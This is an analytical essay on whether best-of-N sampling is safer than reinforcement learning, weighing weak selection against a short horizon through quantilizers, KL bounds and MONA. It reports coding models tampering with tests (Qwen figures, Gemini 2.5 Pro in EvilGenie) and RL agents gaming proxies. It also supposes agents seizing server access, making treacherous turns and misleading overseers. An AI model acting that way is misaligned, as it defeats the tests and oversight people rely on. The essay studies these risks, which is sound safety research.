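# Why best-of-N sampling might be safer: weak selection or short horizon

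## Best-of-N sampling and two explanations of its safety

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model. The model produces N answers to the same request, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-rated answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this procedure leaves the underlying model unchanged, and notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each question, often use related techniques. The main alternatives are reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make highly rated outputs more likely, and agents, which work in a loop, observing the result of each action before taking the next.

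Some people in AI safety consider best-of-N sampling safer, in that it is less likely to game its scorer or to produce a system that gathers power for itself, but the reason is not obvious. It may be that picking the best of a few samples is only a weak form of optimization. Or it may be that each choice is based only on the current answer and ignores everything that comes later. Both explanations apply to a chatbot that drafts four replies and keeps one. Only the second applies if the chatbot drafts a million replies, and only the first applies if the same light selection is used on a week of an agent's work.

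### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to fix a bug that makes a suite of ten tests fail. The model receives the same prompt N times and writes N different patches, because it picks its words partly at random. Its *base distribution* is the probability of each possible patch before selection. The model writes each patch independently, without seeing the others or their scores. A script then runs the tests on every patch, and the share of tests a patch passes is its *proxy score*. The programmer wants working software, which this score measures imperfectly. Best-of-N sampling selects the patch with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

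Now suppose N is four. Three patches are honest attempts to fix the bug and pass six, seven and eight tests. The fourth leaves the bug alone and rewrites the test file so that every test passes. It scores ten out of ten, so best-of-4 returns it. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high proxy score in a way the designer would reject. It can happen without any scheming by the model, as long as one such patch is in the pool and the scorer doesn't detect the change to the test file.

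Coding models do write such patches. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team automatically reviewed the training runs of one of its models and found tampering with the tests in 3.69% of them and with the surrounding evaluation scripts in 8.25%. Those runs succeeded less often than average (47% and 41%, against 60% overall), but the team had already hardened the environment against known shortcuts. A scorer that runs whatever test file it finds would be easier to exploit. The behavior also varies between models. Of the three proprietary coding agents that *EvilGenie* (2025) examined most closely, only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file.

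If each draw tampers with the tests 3.69% of the time, as in the Qwen figure, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one such patch is 1 − (1 − 0.0369)^N, which is 14% for N = 4, 45% for N = 16 and 91% for N = 64. Whether a tampered patch then wins depends on how the honest patches score. On an easy bug, several honest patches will also score ten out of ten, and the tie-break will often pick one of those. On a hard bug, where no honest patch gets full marks, one tampered patch is enough to win. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores coding agents on both visible and held-out tests, similarly found that the gap between the two pass rates grows with the complexity of the task.

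Rewriting the test file is a single-step hack because it takes only one action. A multi-step hack needs several actions that raise the score only in combination. For example, an agent might obtain write access to the server that stores the tests, then change them an hour later. Obtaining access doesn't raise the score by itself, but it resembles *power-seeking*, which means gaining resources, access or influence because they help with almost any goal. Whether a procedure favours such an action depends on its *horizon*, the number of later steps or consequences that count when an output is chosen or reinforced. The horizon is very short if a scorer tests one patch and stops. If the scorer evaluates only the state of the repository after two hundred commands, it in effect gives credit to the early command that secured the access.

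Agents usually also have a *feedback loop*, in which the model sees the results or scores of earlier attempts before it makes the next one. In the running example, it would see that tests three and seven still fail, change the code and rerun the suite. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, treats this iterative refinement and best-of-N as separate strategies, and describes hybrids that refine several candidates and then choose among them. The loop matters for safety because the model can learn about the scorer as well as the bug. After a few rounds, it may have noticed that the failing tests are in a file it can write to.

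### Counting selection in bits

Calling best-of-N "weak" requires a measure of optimization strength. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method ranks all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them, then finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal, so achieving a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later forum post, applies the same calculation to a million random tries and gets 19.9 bits, but criticizes the measure for reflecting how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is.

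Best-of-N fits this scale unusually well because it consists of random tries. If the base distribution serves as the measure over outcomes, the best of N draws typically lands around the top 1/N by proxy score, which is log2 N bits, or 2 bits for four samples, 4 bits for sixteen, and 10 bits for 1,024. Each further bit requires doubling N. Best-of-N can also raise the probability of any single output by at most a factor of N, or log2 N bits. Quantilizers, which sample at random from a top slice of the base distribution, have the same kind of cap. These bits measure only proxy score, by which the tampered patch ranks very high.

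The number of bits also depends heavily on the choice of prior. Yudkowsky defined the measure relative to a prior that describes the unoptimized probabilities, and more than one prior could fit that description. A working patch is extremely improbable among random strings of characters, but it might be a one-in-ten event for a model trained on millions of repositories. *Selection pressure*, as people apply the term to best-of-N, is the shift away from the model's own distribution. It leaves out all the optimization from training, so it can be as low as two bits even when the model is already dangerous.

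A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised a different worry, that the metric ignores the number of trials and how many of them had to run in series. This seems like the more serious gap here. A thousand independent draws could hit as small a target as ten rounds in which the model studies its last result, and so score the same number of bits, but only the ten rounds give the model a chance to work out how the scorer behaves.

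### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thought that Yudkowsky's measure conflated two kinds of optimization, and he distinguished them in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process can try many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only on its final output. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a candidate solution and scores the result. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly a hundred trajectories and keep the best, so each correction affects both the result and what the missile can do afterwards.

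Under this division, best-of-N is nearly the simplest form of selection. Demski describes the simplest form as a filter that accepts some elements and rejects others, and remarks that its ability to optimize is limited because it gets only one iteration. Natural selection is also a filter, but it is far more powerful because it breeds from the survivors and filters again. Best-of-N does not generate new candidates from the one it selects. Demski was not writing about language models, but the remark about having only one iteration is probably the closest the essay comes to the weak-selection explanation.

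Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it involves both selection and control. Training tries out many behaviours and adjusts toward those that score well, which is selection, but it produces a policy that has to act in the world, which is control. Demski observes that people often build effective controllers by search, and that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put search inside it. The standard example is a chess program, which plays a single game in which every move matters and chooses each move by examining many alternatives. So whether something is selection or control often depends on which layer of the system one is looking at. Demski ends the essay still somewhat confused about the distinction, and considers that it may classify kinds of analysis better than kinds of object.

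The essay's few remarks on danger imply that selection is, if anything, less safe than control. Demski suggests that a trained system which plans by internal search is more likely to make a deliberate treacherous turn (behaving well until misbehaviour can succeed) than a controller without such search, which might be badly misaligned but would not plan its betrayal. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) gives a similar reason for concern. It defines direct optimization as computing the best response to a new situation on the spot, and says that AI safety researchers have often pictured an advanced AI as doing mainly that. Best-of-N does a small amount of direct optimization, but this is less worrying because the search happens outside the model, over complete answers and against a human-chosen scorer, and people can inspect every rejected candidate.

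### Who holds that selection is safer

The general claim is that systems that get their results by sampling many options and picking one are safer than systems that get the same results by acting, observing and correcting. This is more an informal intuition than a thesis with named defenders.

The clearest exchange about it took place on the Alignment Forum, under *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Buck wrote that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model helpful, and added that many commenters on the sister site LessWrong disagreed, without arguments that Buck found compelling. One commenter, davidad, replied that human raters reward things like impressive-looking reasoning, which in ordinary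 text goes along with sound reasoning. Reinforcement learning optimizes the appearance until it no longer goes along with sound reasoning, while filtering "preserves the correlations while optimising". Davidad claimed this advantage even for "equally powerful filtering", so the argument does not depend on filters being weak. It is best treated as a third explanation, in which the advantage comes from the base model.

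Another commenter, Erik Jenner, suspected that filtering may only seem safer because people almost never filter hard enough to match what fine-tuning achieves. If so, the apparent safety comes from weak selection and would vanish at equal strength. LawrenceC made the same argument, noting that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that would take about ten trillion draws from the base model to turn up. LawrenceC added that nobody will ever run best-of-ten-trillion, and that it would not clearly be safe if somebody did. The horizon came up only in passing, when davidad noted that training a model to predict the next word involves one step of lookahead, whereas reinforcement learning can carve forward-looking "grooves" into whole sequences of behaviour. davidad was talking about pretraining, but the point carries over fairly naturally to a filter that judges one output at a time.

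Few writers have posed the head-to-head question in print. The closest work is *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares three ways of optimizing against a flawed scorer: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its standing prompt. The paper uses definitions, small proofs and a five-output numerical example, with no new experiments on language models, and it covers reward hacking but not power-seeking. Wahi finds no "unconditional safety ladder" among the three methods. Aggressive selection against a poor scorer can do more harm than a well-constrained training run, because the harm depends on whether the method can reach the outputs that the scorer gets wrong.

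Other comparisons are related to the question but do not directly answer it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared repeated sampling with a range of self-correction methods, using the same amount of generated text for each. No method did significantly better than plain sampling, and six did significantly worse, all of which have the model judge or rewrite its own output. The paper measured accuracy, so its result is a reason to prefer sampling for efficiency but is not evidence about safety. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built by calling a language model repeatedly lower the risk, because they keep their goals in readable text and behave predictably. This is close to the opposite of the claim that best-of-N is safer, but they do not compare these agents with best-of-N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human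 Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with the textbook, warns that picking the top-scoring response can make reward hacking worse when the reward model is flawed.

### Pulling the two explanations apart

The weak-selection explanation is that choosing among N samples shifts the model's output distribution by at most log2 N bits, which is too little to make rare hacks or elaborate schemes likely. The short-horizon explanation is that each choice depends only on the outputs being compared, so selection doesn't favour actions whose benefits come later, as the benefits of gaining power usually do.

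A single best-of-4 patch involves weak selection and a short horizon, while reinforcement learning on whole coding runs has neither property. The Qwen Team trains its agents this second way. Tests check only the final state of the repository, and the result counts for the entire run. Comparing these two systems can't show which property explains any difference in safety, because they differ in both. That requires systems with only one of the properties.

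It is easy to combine weak selection with a long horizon. Suppose a coding agent works on the bug from start to finish four separate times, and we keep the run whose final repository passes the most tests. This is still only two bits of selection, but a run in which the agent grabbed server access early is now more likely to be kept if that led to the tests passing.

Selection can be strong even when the horizon is short. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered a simulated robot arm whose model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences, a physics simulator predicted five control steps of each, and the arm carried out the sequence with the best predicted score before choosing again. An episode could last 200 steps, which allows 40 such choices.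 Each choice applies up to 6.2 bits of selection, so the total can approach 250 bits, although the simulator never predicts more than five steps ahead. The arm observes where its last movement left it, so a short horizon is compatible with a feedback loop. Training can also combine strong selection with a short horizon, as in MONA, a form of reinforcement learning that does not reward a step for its later consequences.

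If best-of-N is safe because its selection is weak, the four complete coding runs should be fairly safe and the robot should not be. If it is safe because its horizon is short, the reverse should be true.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak selection** | Best-of-4 on a single patch, scored by one run of the tests (2 bits) | Best-of-4 on complete runs of a coding agent, scored on the final repository (2 bits) |
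| **Strong selection** | The robot arm of Khattar and colleagues: best-of-75 at each of up to 40 decisions, each scored five steps ahead (up to about 250 bits) | Reinforcement learning on complete coding runs, as practised by the Qwen Team (no cap set by a sample count) |

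## The case that weak selection makes best-of-N safer

The case rests on the fact that best-of-N always returns one of the N answers it sampled from the model. If the model almost never produces a certain kind of answer, a small sample will almost never contain one for the scorer to choose.

Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in 0.1% of its patches, and a programmer runs best-of-16. The pool contains a tampered patch with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, and the programmer cannot receive one more often than that. For any kind of output with base probability p, the same reasoning gives

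P(best-of-N returns it) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

The second step is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. This gives the *ratio cap*, which means that best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output or set of outputs by at most N (log2 N bits).

### What the cap covers

The proof holds for any scorer, even a buggy one or one that an adversary wrote to rank tampered patches first. In that worst case, the programmer gets a tampered patch whenever the pool has one, so the first inequality becomes an equality. The cap also applies to any other rule that returns one of N independent draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses one such rule, soft best-of-N, which picks among the N candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked.

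The proof doesn't depend on horizon either. An output can be a single patch or a run of two hundred commands, and its score can depend on the output alone or on everything that follows from it over the next year. If an agent gains unauthorised server access in 0.1% of its runs, best-of-16 on complete runs returns such a run at most 1.6% of the time, even if the access is what makes the tests pass. So the weak-selection explanation, if it works, also covers the long-horizon case of choosing among complete coding runs.

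The cap also applies when harms differ in size. If each output has a harm score of zero or more, the returned output's score cannot exceed the sum of the scores of all N draws. On average, that sum is N times the score of one draw, so the expected harm from best-of-N is at most N times that of the base model. This holds for every such way of scoring harm, including ones nobody thought to write down.

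The reassurance this offers depends on p as much as on N. If p is 0.1%, a programmer who wants to keep the risk below 1% can draw about ten patches. With a thousand draws, the risk could be as high as 63%, and with ten thousand it could be close to 100%. If p is one in a billion, the risk from a thousand draws is at most one in a million. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, and it regularly finds the one-in-ten-trillion sentences that LawrenceC mentioned. Best-of-16 would return such a sentence at most sixteen times in ten trillion.

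### Errors in the scorer

The cap also limits how much a flawed scorer can distort the selection. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) start from a scorer whose mean squared error is ε² on ordinary outputs of the base model. The scorer may do worse on the selected outputs, but best-of-N makes no output more than N times as common as before, so the average error on selected outputs is at most √N times ε. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 for best-of-4 and 0.2 for best-of-16. At N = 400 it reaches 1, the largest error possible on that scale, and so provides no guarantee.

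Their main theorem bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy. The bound has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the other, the √N error term, grows. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss increases at that rate, so the growth is not just an artifact of the proof. The guarantee improves when the better policy has a ratio cap of its own. The first part then falls exponentially once N passes that cap, so a fairly small N is enough.

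Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure the scorer's error differently, by how often it ranks two base-model outputs in the wrong order. If it misorders 1% of pairs, the cap implies that best-of-N's win rate against the base model, as judged by the scorer, differs from the true win rate by at most N percentage points. They prove that, measured by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that only samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that best-of-N is suboptimal, because they measure expected reward.

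Expected reward seems a better measure than win rate for a safety argument. A win rate counts a patch that wipes the production database as one lost comparison, the same as a patch with clumsy variable names.

### The average shift, measured by KL divergence

The ratio cap describes the output that gains the most. Research on language models more often reports an average, the KL divergence, which has a well-known formula for best-of-N.

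Assume that no two outputs have the same score and that each is individually very unlikely. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the base distribution that it outscores. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of N draws ranks below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). Since the base density is 1 everywhere, this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under the new distribution:

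KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln(N·u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N−1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · ln u du = ln N − (N−1)/N.

The last integral equals −1/N. The answer is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | KL divergence (bits) | Ratio cap, log2 N (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6.00 |
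| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 9.97 |

For large N, the KL divergence is about 1.44 bits below the cap, because only outputs with the very highest scores become N times as likely. With N = 16, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, one at the lower edge of the top sixteenth becomes about 6 times as likely, and one at the 83rd percentile is as likely as before. An output with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

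Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability 1/2^N, so it almost always returns the better one when N is large. The true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

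The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice in the pool. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest single output. With N = 16 and no output likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula can be far off for a question with a short, obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues tried "What is the capital of France?" on a small Gemma model, the formula was loose at an N of only about 20. Aminian and colleagues note that later work by Youssef Mroueh obtains similar bounds without assuming that every score is different.

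Ties matter a good deal for code. Ten tests allow only eleven scores, and on an easy bug perhaps a quarter of all base patches pass every test. With random tie-breaking, best-of-N raises the probability of all these patches by the same factor, which can't exceed four however large N is, because their total probability can't exceed 100%. A tampered patch that also gets full marks and has a base probability of 0.1% would never rise above 0.4%. On a hard bug, where only tampered patches get full marks, ties give no such protection, and best-of-N will almost certainly return one after a million draws.

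### Why the cap is stronger than a limit on KL

The KL divergence is an average, and an average can hide a very large change to something very rare. Take an output with a base probability of 10^-12, and suppose a new policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10^-12) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats.

Best-of-4 has a larger KL divergence from the base model, 0.64 nats. Yet it can make the rare output at most four times as likely, while the first policy made it ten billion times as likely. If that output is a catastrophe, the first policy causes it about once in a hundred uses, and best-of-4 at most four times in a trillion. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 that raised only this output's probability could produce it about 2.8% of the time.

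This matters for the comparison with reinforcement learning because, as Beirami and colleagues explain, most alignment methods are designed to maximize reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. The exact solution multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.05, and nearly all base outputs score close to 0, then a rare output with a reward of 1 becomes almost e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely. The KL penalty does little to prevent this increase. Whether a real scorer would give such an output the top score depends on how heavy the tails of its errors are.

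Huang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the example above, the average ratio under the new policy is about 100 million for the policy with the 1% catastrophe and about 2.3 for best-of-4, so this measure distinguishes the two. Under the chi-squared penalty, the largest ratio is roughly the reward range divided by β, which is about 20 for the same numbers. This suggests that the important difference may be whether a procedure caps the ratio, not whether it uses sampling or training. By this argument, a training method with a cap of 20 would be about as safe as best-of-20.

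### Quantilizers

The ratio cap was a safety proposal before anyone applied it to language models. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggested in 2015 that a powerful AI should be a quantilizer. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, instead of always taking the action with the highest expected utility. Taylor worried about utility functions that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

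Taylor proved a guarantee and an optimality theorem. The guarantee is that, for any non-negative cost function, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the base's, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. This holds because a quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

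The optimality theorem is that no other procedure with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. Suppose some procedure gave an action more than 1/q times its base probability. A cost function that is zero everywhere except on that action would then violate the guarantee. So a guarantee that covers every cost function is equivalent to capping each action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. To maximize expected utility under this cap, a procedure raises the best action's probability to its limit, then the next best action's, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The procedure then samples from exactly the top fraction q of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer.

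The theorem suits someone who knows that the base distribution is fairly safe but not which of its outputs are dangerous. Someone who can identify dangerous outputs, for example with a filter that detects patches that change the test file, can do better by removing them directly.

Best-of-N has the same ratio cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but it doesn't always return an output from the top 1/N, as the quantilizer does. It does so only if at least one of its N draws falls there, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N. That is 68% for N = 4, 64% for N = 16, and approaches 63% as N grows. Otherwise, it returns the best of N draws that all fall below the top 1/N.

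Beirami and colleagues study rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing outputs until one reaches a fixed score. This is effectively a quantilizer. If a fraction q of base outputs reach that score, the procedure needs 1/q draws on average, its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/q), and its output beats a fresh draw from the base model with probability 1 − q/2. For best-of-N, that probability is at most N/(N+1).

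| | Best-of-16 | Quantilizer with q = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor on any output | 16 | 16 |
| Chance of landing in the top 1/16 | 64% | 100% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| Win rate against one base draw | 94.1% | 96.9% |

Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N offers the better trade-off because it wins more often for a given KL divergence, which measures average drift. A quantilizer with the same 1.84 nats as best-of-16 would win only about 92% of the time, but it would multiply the probability of any output by at most 6.3, compared with 16 for best-of-16. The quantilizer therefore looks better to someone who worries more about rare disasters than about average drift. Taylor's theorem is about limiting rare disasters, so it supports best-of-N only as a close approximation to a quantilizer.

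The approximation is easy to improve. In best-of-N, N determines both how much computation the user spends and how strong the selection is. Sriraman and Block separate the two with a rule that draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top N/M. With 1,000 patches and M = 16, it picks at random from the 63 highest-scoring patches. No output becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however many more patches the programmer draws. They derived the rule by looking for the policy that maximizes proxy score minus a penalty on probability ratios above M. The exact solution samples from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which makes it a quantilizer. In their bounds, the reward-hacking term then depends on M and no longer grows with N.

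MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games, where the caps of successive choices can multiply. But an agent that merely aims for a good enough result might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would certainly get one, and MIRI thought a quantilizer was unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution.

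### The objection from bounded output

An early critic on the Alignment Forum thought that quantilizers were an old and bad idea under a new name. The critic claimed that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to log2(1/q) bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits.

First, an optimizer limited to n bits has fewer than 2^(n+1) strategies to choose from. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the strategy the optimizer picks has a base probability of at least 1/2^n, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with q set to that probability draws only from strategies at least as good as that one, so it does no worse than the optimizer.

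The other half uses a pseudo-random generator that lists strategies as if sampling from the base distribution. About one in every 2^n entries belongs to the top 1/2^n, so one will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries, and its position takes only about n bits to write down. The limited optimizer can therefore output an instruction to run that entry and do as well as the quantilizer.

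The critic took this as a refutation because MIRI researchers had already mostly decided that restricting an AI's inputs and outputs was an unsatisfactory way to control it. A few well-chosen bits can be dangerous if the world contains the machinery to act on them. For example, the critic imagined a strategy of walking to a computer and typing in a particular program.

In best-of-N, the scorer contributes only the number of the winning draw. With sixteen draws this is four bits, which is enough to pick a plan but not to compose one. The model must have written any elaborate scheme in the pool without the scorer's help. This argument is weaker at large N. Choosing the best of a trillion draws supplies about 40 bits, as much as five characters of text, and some five-character commands can do a lot of damage.

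The equivalence also requires a base distribution that gives non-negligible probability to every short program. A cap relative to such a distribution provides little assurance of safety, because random short programs are not known to be safe. A language model fixing a bug has a very different distribution. A short program that launches a rogue AI might have a probability of only 10^-12 as a patch, and best-of-16 would raise that to less than 2 × 10^-11. So the objection is best read as a warning about unsafe base models, and it doesn't invalidate the cap.

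### When the guarantee fails

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower an action's true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption. It splits an action's true value into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer did not. The implicit reward is known only to average at least −k over human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance, which the paper treats as the best strategy, depends on the limits of the implicit reward.

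| Implicit reward of a single action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Cannot exceed some ceiling | Quantilizing |
| Cannot fall below some floor | Either full optimization or pure imitation, whichever bound is higher |
| No ceiling and no floor | Pure imitation; every other strategy can do arbitrarily badly |

If the implicit reward is at most c, a quantilizer's implicit reward averages at least −k/q − c(1−q)/q. Carey's proof relies only on the quantilizer's ratio cap, so the same bound holds for best-of-N with N in place of 1/q, which gives −kN − c(N−1). Suppose patches from the base model lose 0.02 points on average through faults that the tests miss, and hidden benefits are impossible, so c is zero. Best-of-16 then loses at most 0.32 points on average. If a patch can also have a hidden benefit of up to 0.05 points, the maximum average loss rises to 1.07 points.

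Hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in a base model's average record. A model might introduce a serious security hole in 1% of its patches and close an equally serious one in another 1%, so someone who judged it by its average effect would think it harmless. Selection on test results could then make the first kind of patch 16 times as common and eliminate the second. This doesn't contradict the ratio cap, which still holds for the introduced holes counted alone.

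The case is easier when there is a floor, meaning that no action can lose more than a fixed amount. One may then as well take the highest-scoring action, unless the worst-case loss is too large to accept, in which case imitation is better. Quantilizing falls between the two, and its guarantee is weaker than that of at least one of them. With neither a ceiling nor a floor, any departure from the base distribution makes some action more common and another less common. If the more common action has an enormous hidden harm and the less common one has a matching benefit, the average over demonstrations stays the same, but the departure ruins the result.

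In the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey asked which of these cases is realistic. Carey thought the case without limits fit a fully autonomous system with open-ended effects, since any action might have vast consequences, good or bad. The case with a ceiling could fit narrower tasks if doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, everything important appears in either the stated goal or the demonstrations, and the system does not make large unseen benefits rarer. Fixing a bug under best-of-4 probably comes close to meeting these conditions, while running a company for a year does not, even though the number of bits of selection could be the same.

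Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a proxy reward that differed from the true objective. In Mountain Car, the car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, while the true objective penalised a known trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and scores indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human playthroughs that scored highest on the proxy, from the top 50% down to the top 1%. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the playthroughs and one trained on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

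Reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in every game, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer was clearly better than the imitator, but larger fractions gave no substantial improvement. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game where the implicit reward had a ceiling and the theory's guarantee applied, so the results do not follow the theorems closely. One reason may be that the quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited set of playthroughs. A 1% fraction of the 380 pinball games is about four games, and a network trained to imitate four games only roughly approximates the distribution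 with the cap.

In one respect, these experiments support weak selection over a short horizon as the explanation for safety. The quantilizers ranked complete episodes by total proxy reward, so their horizon was the whole game, yet they avoided the hacks that reinforcement learning found. But their base distribution consisted of people playing the games more or less as intended, and the imitator, which applied no selection, also avoided the hacks. The human play may therefore explain the good behaviour as much as the limit on selection does.

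## The case that a short horizon makes best-of-N safer

The short-horizon explanation doesn't depend on the number of drafts. Suppose one patch in a pool of any size secretly opens a way into the server that stores the tests. That would make next week's tests easier to fake, but it wouldn't help the patch get selected, because the script has already scored the patches on today's tests and picks the one that passed the most.

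The most developed version of this argument concerns training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a form of reinforcement learning in which an action earns credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's opinion of where it will lead. The paper cites approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, as a forerunner. Such an agent takes the action that an overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one it expects to have the best results.

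### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards the action at step i that maximizes the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T),

where r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after the first and adds the overseer's approval:

r(i) + A(i).

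Here A(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose the coding agent gets write access to the test server, which earns no reward, and an hour later rewrites the tests, which earns 1. With γ set to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first action with the full point and makes it more common. MONA credits it with 0 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who can't see why a bug fix needs that server will give it zero or a negative score. This works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a hack. But if the agent already has access for some other reason, rewriting the tests earns the point immediately, and MONA reinforces it just as ordinary training would.

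An agent trained this way can still act with the future in mind. *MONA*, a blog post about the paper by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, distinguishes two ways training can teach foresight. In "foresight-via-optimization", the algorithm passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that led to them, so the agent can learn plans that nobody understands. In "foresight-via-reward", a person rewards an action because it looks useful for later, so the agent learns only plans that make sense to that person. MONA removes the first and keeps the second. A model can also plan without either. For example, a model trained only to predict the next word still writes coherent paragraphs because it imitates people who plan.

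An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, this holds exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for that decision. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the state that its action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows the arrows from an action to the next state, then to the state after that, and so on to the last reward. All those rewards count for the action under ordinary training, but the later ones don't under MONA.

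The agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, and so to mislead the overseer, for example by making a bad step look promising. A theorem about incentives also can't rule out luck. The first half of a hack may happen to earn reward by itself, in which case an agent with a short horizon can take that step for its own sake and then be in a position to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but they say they have no guarantee. They also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward.

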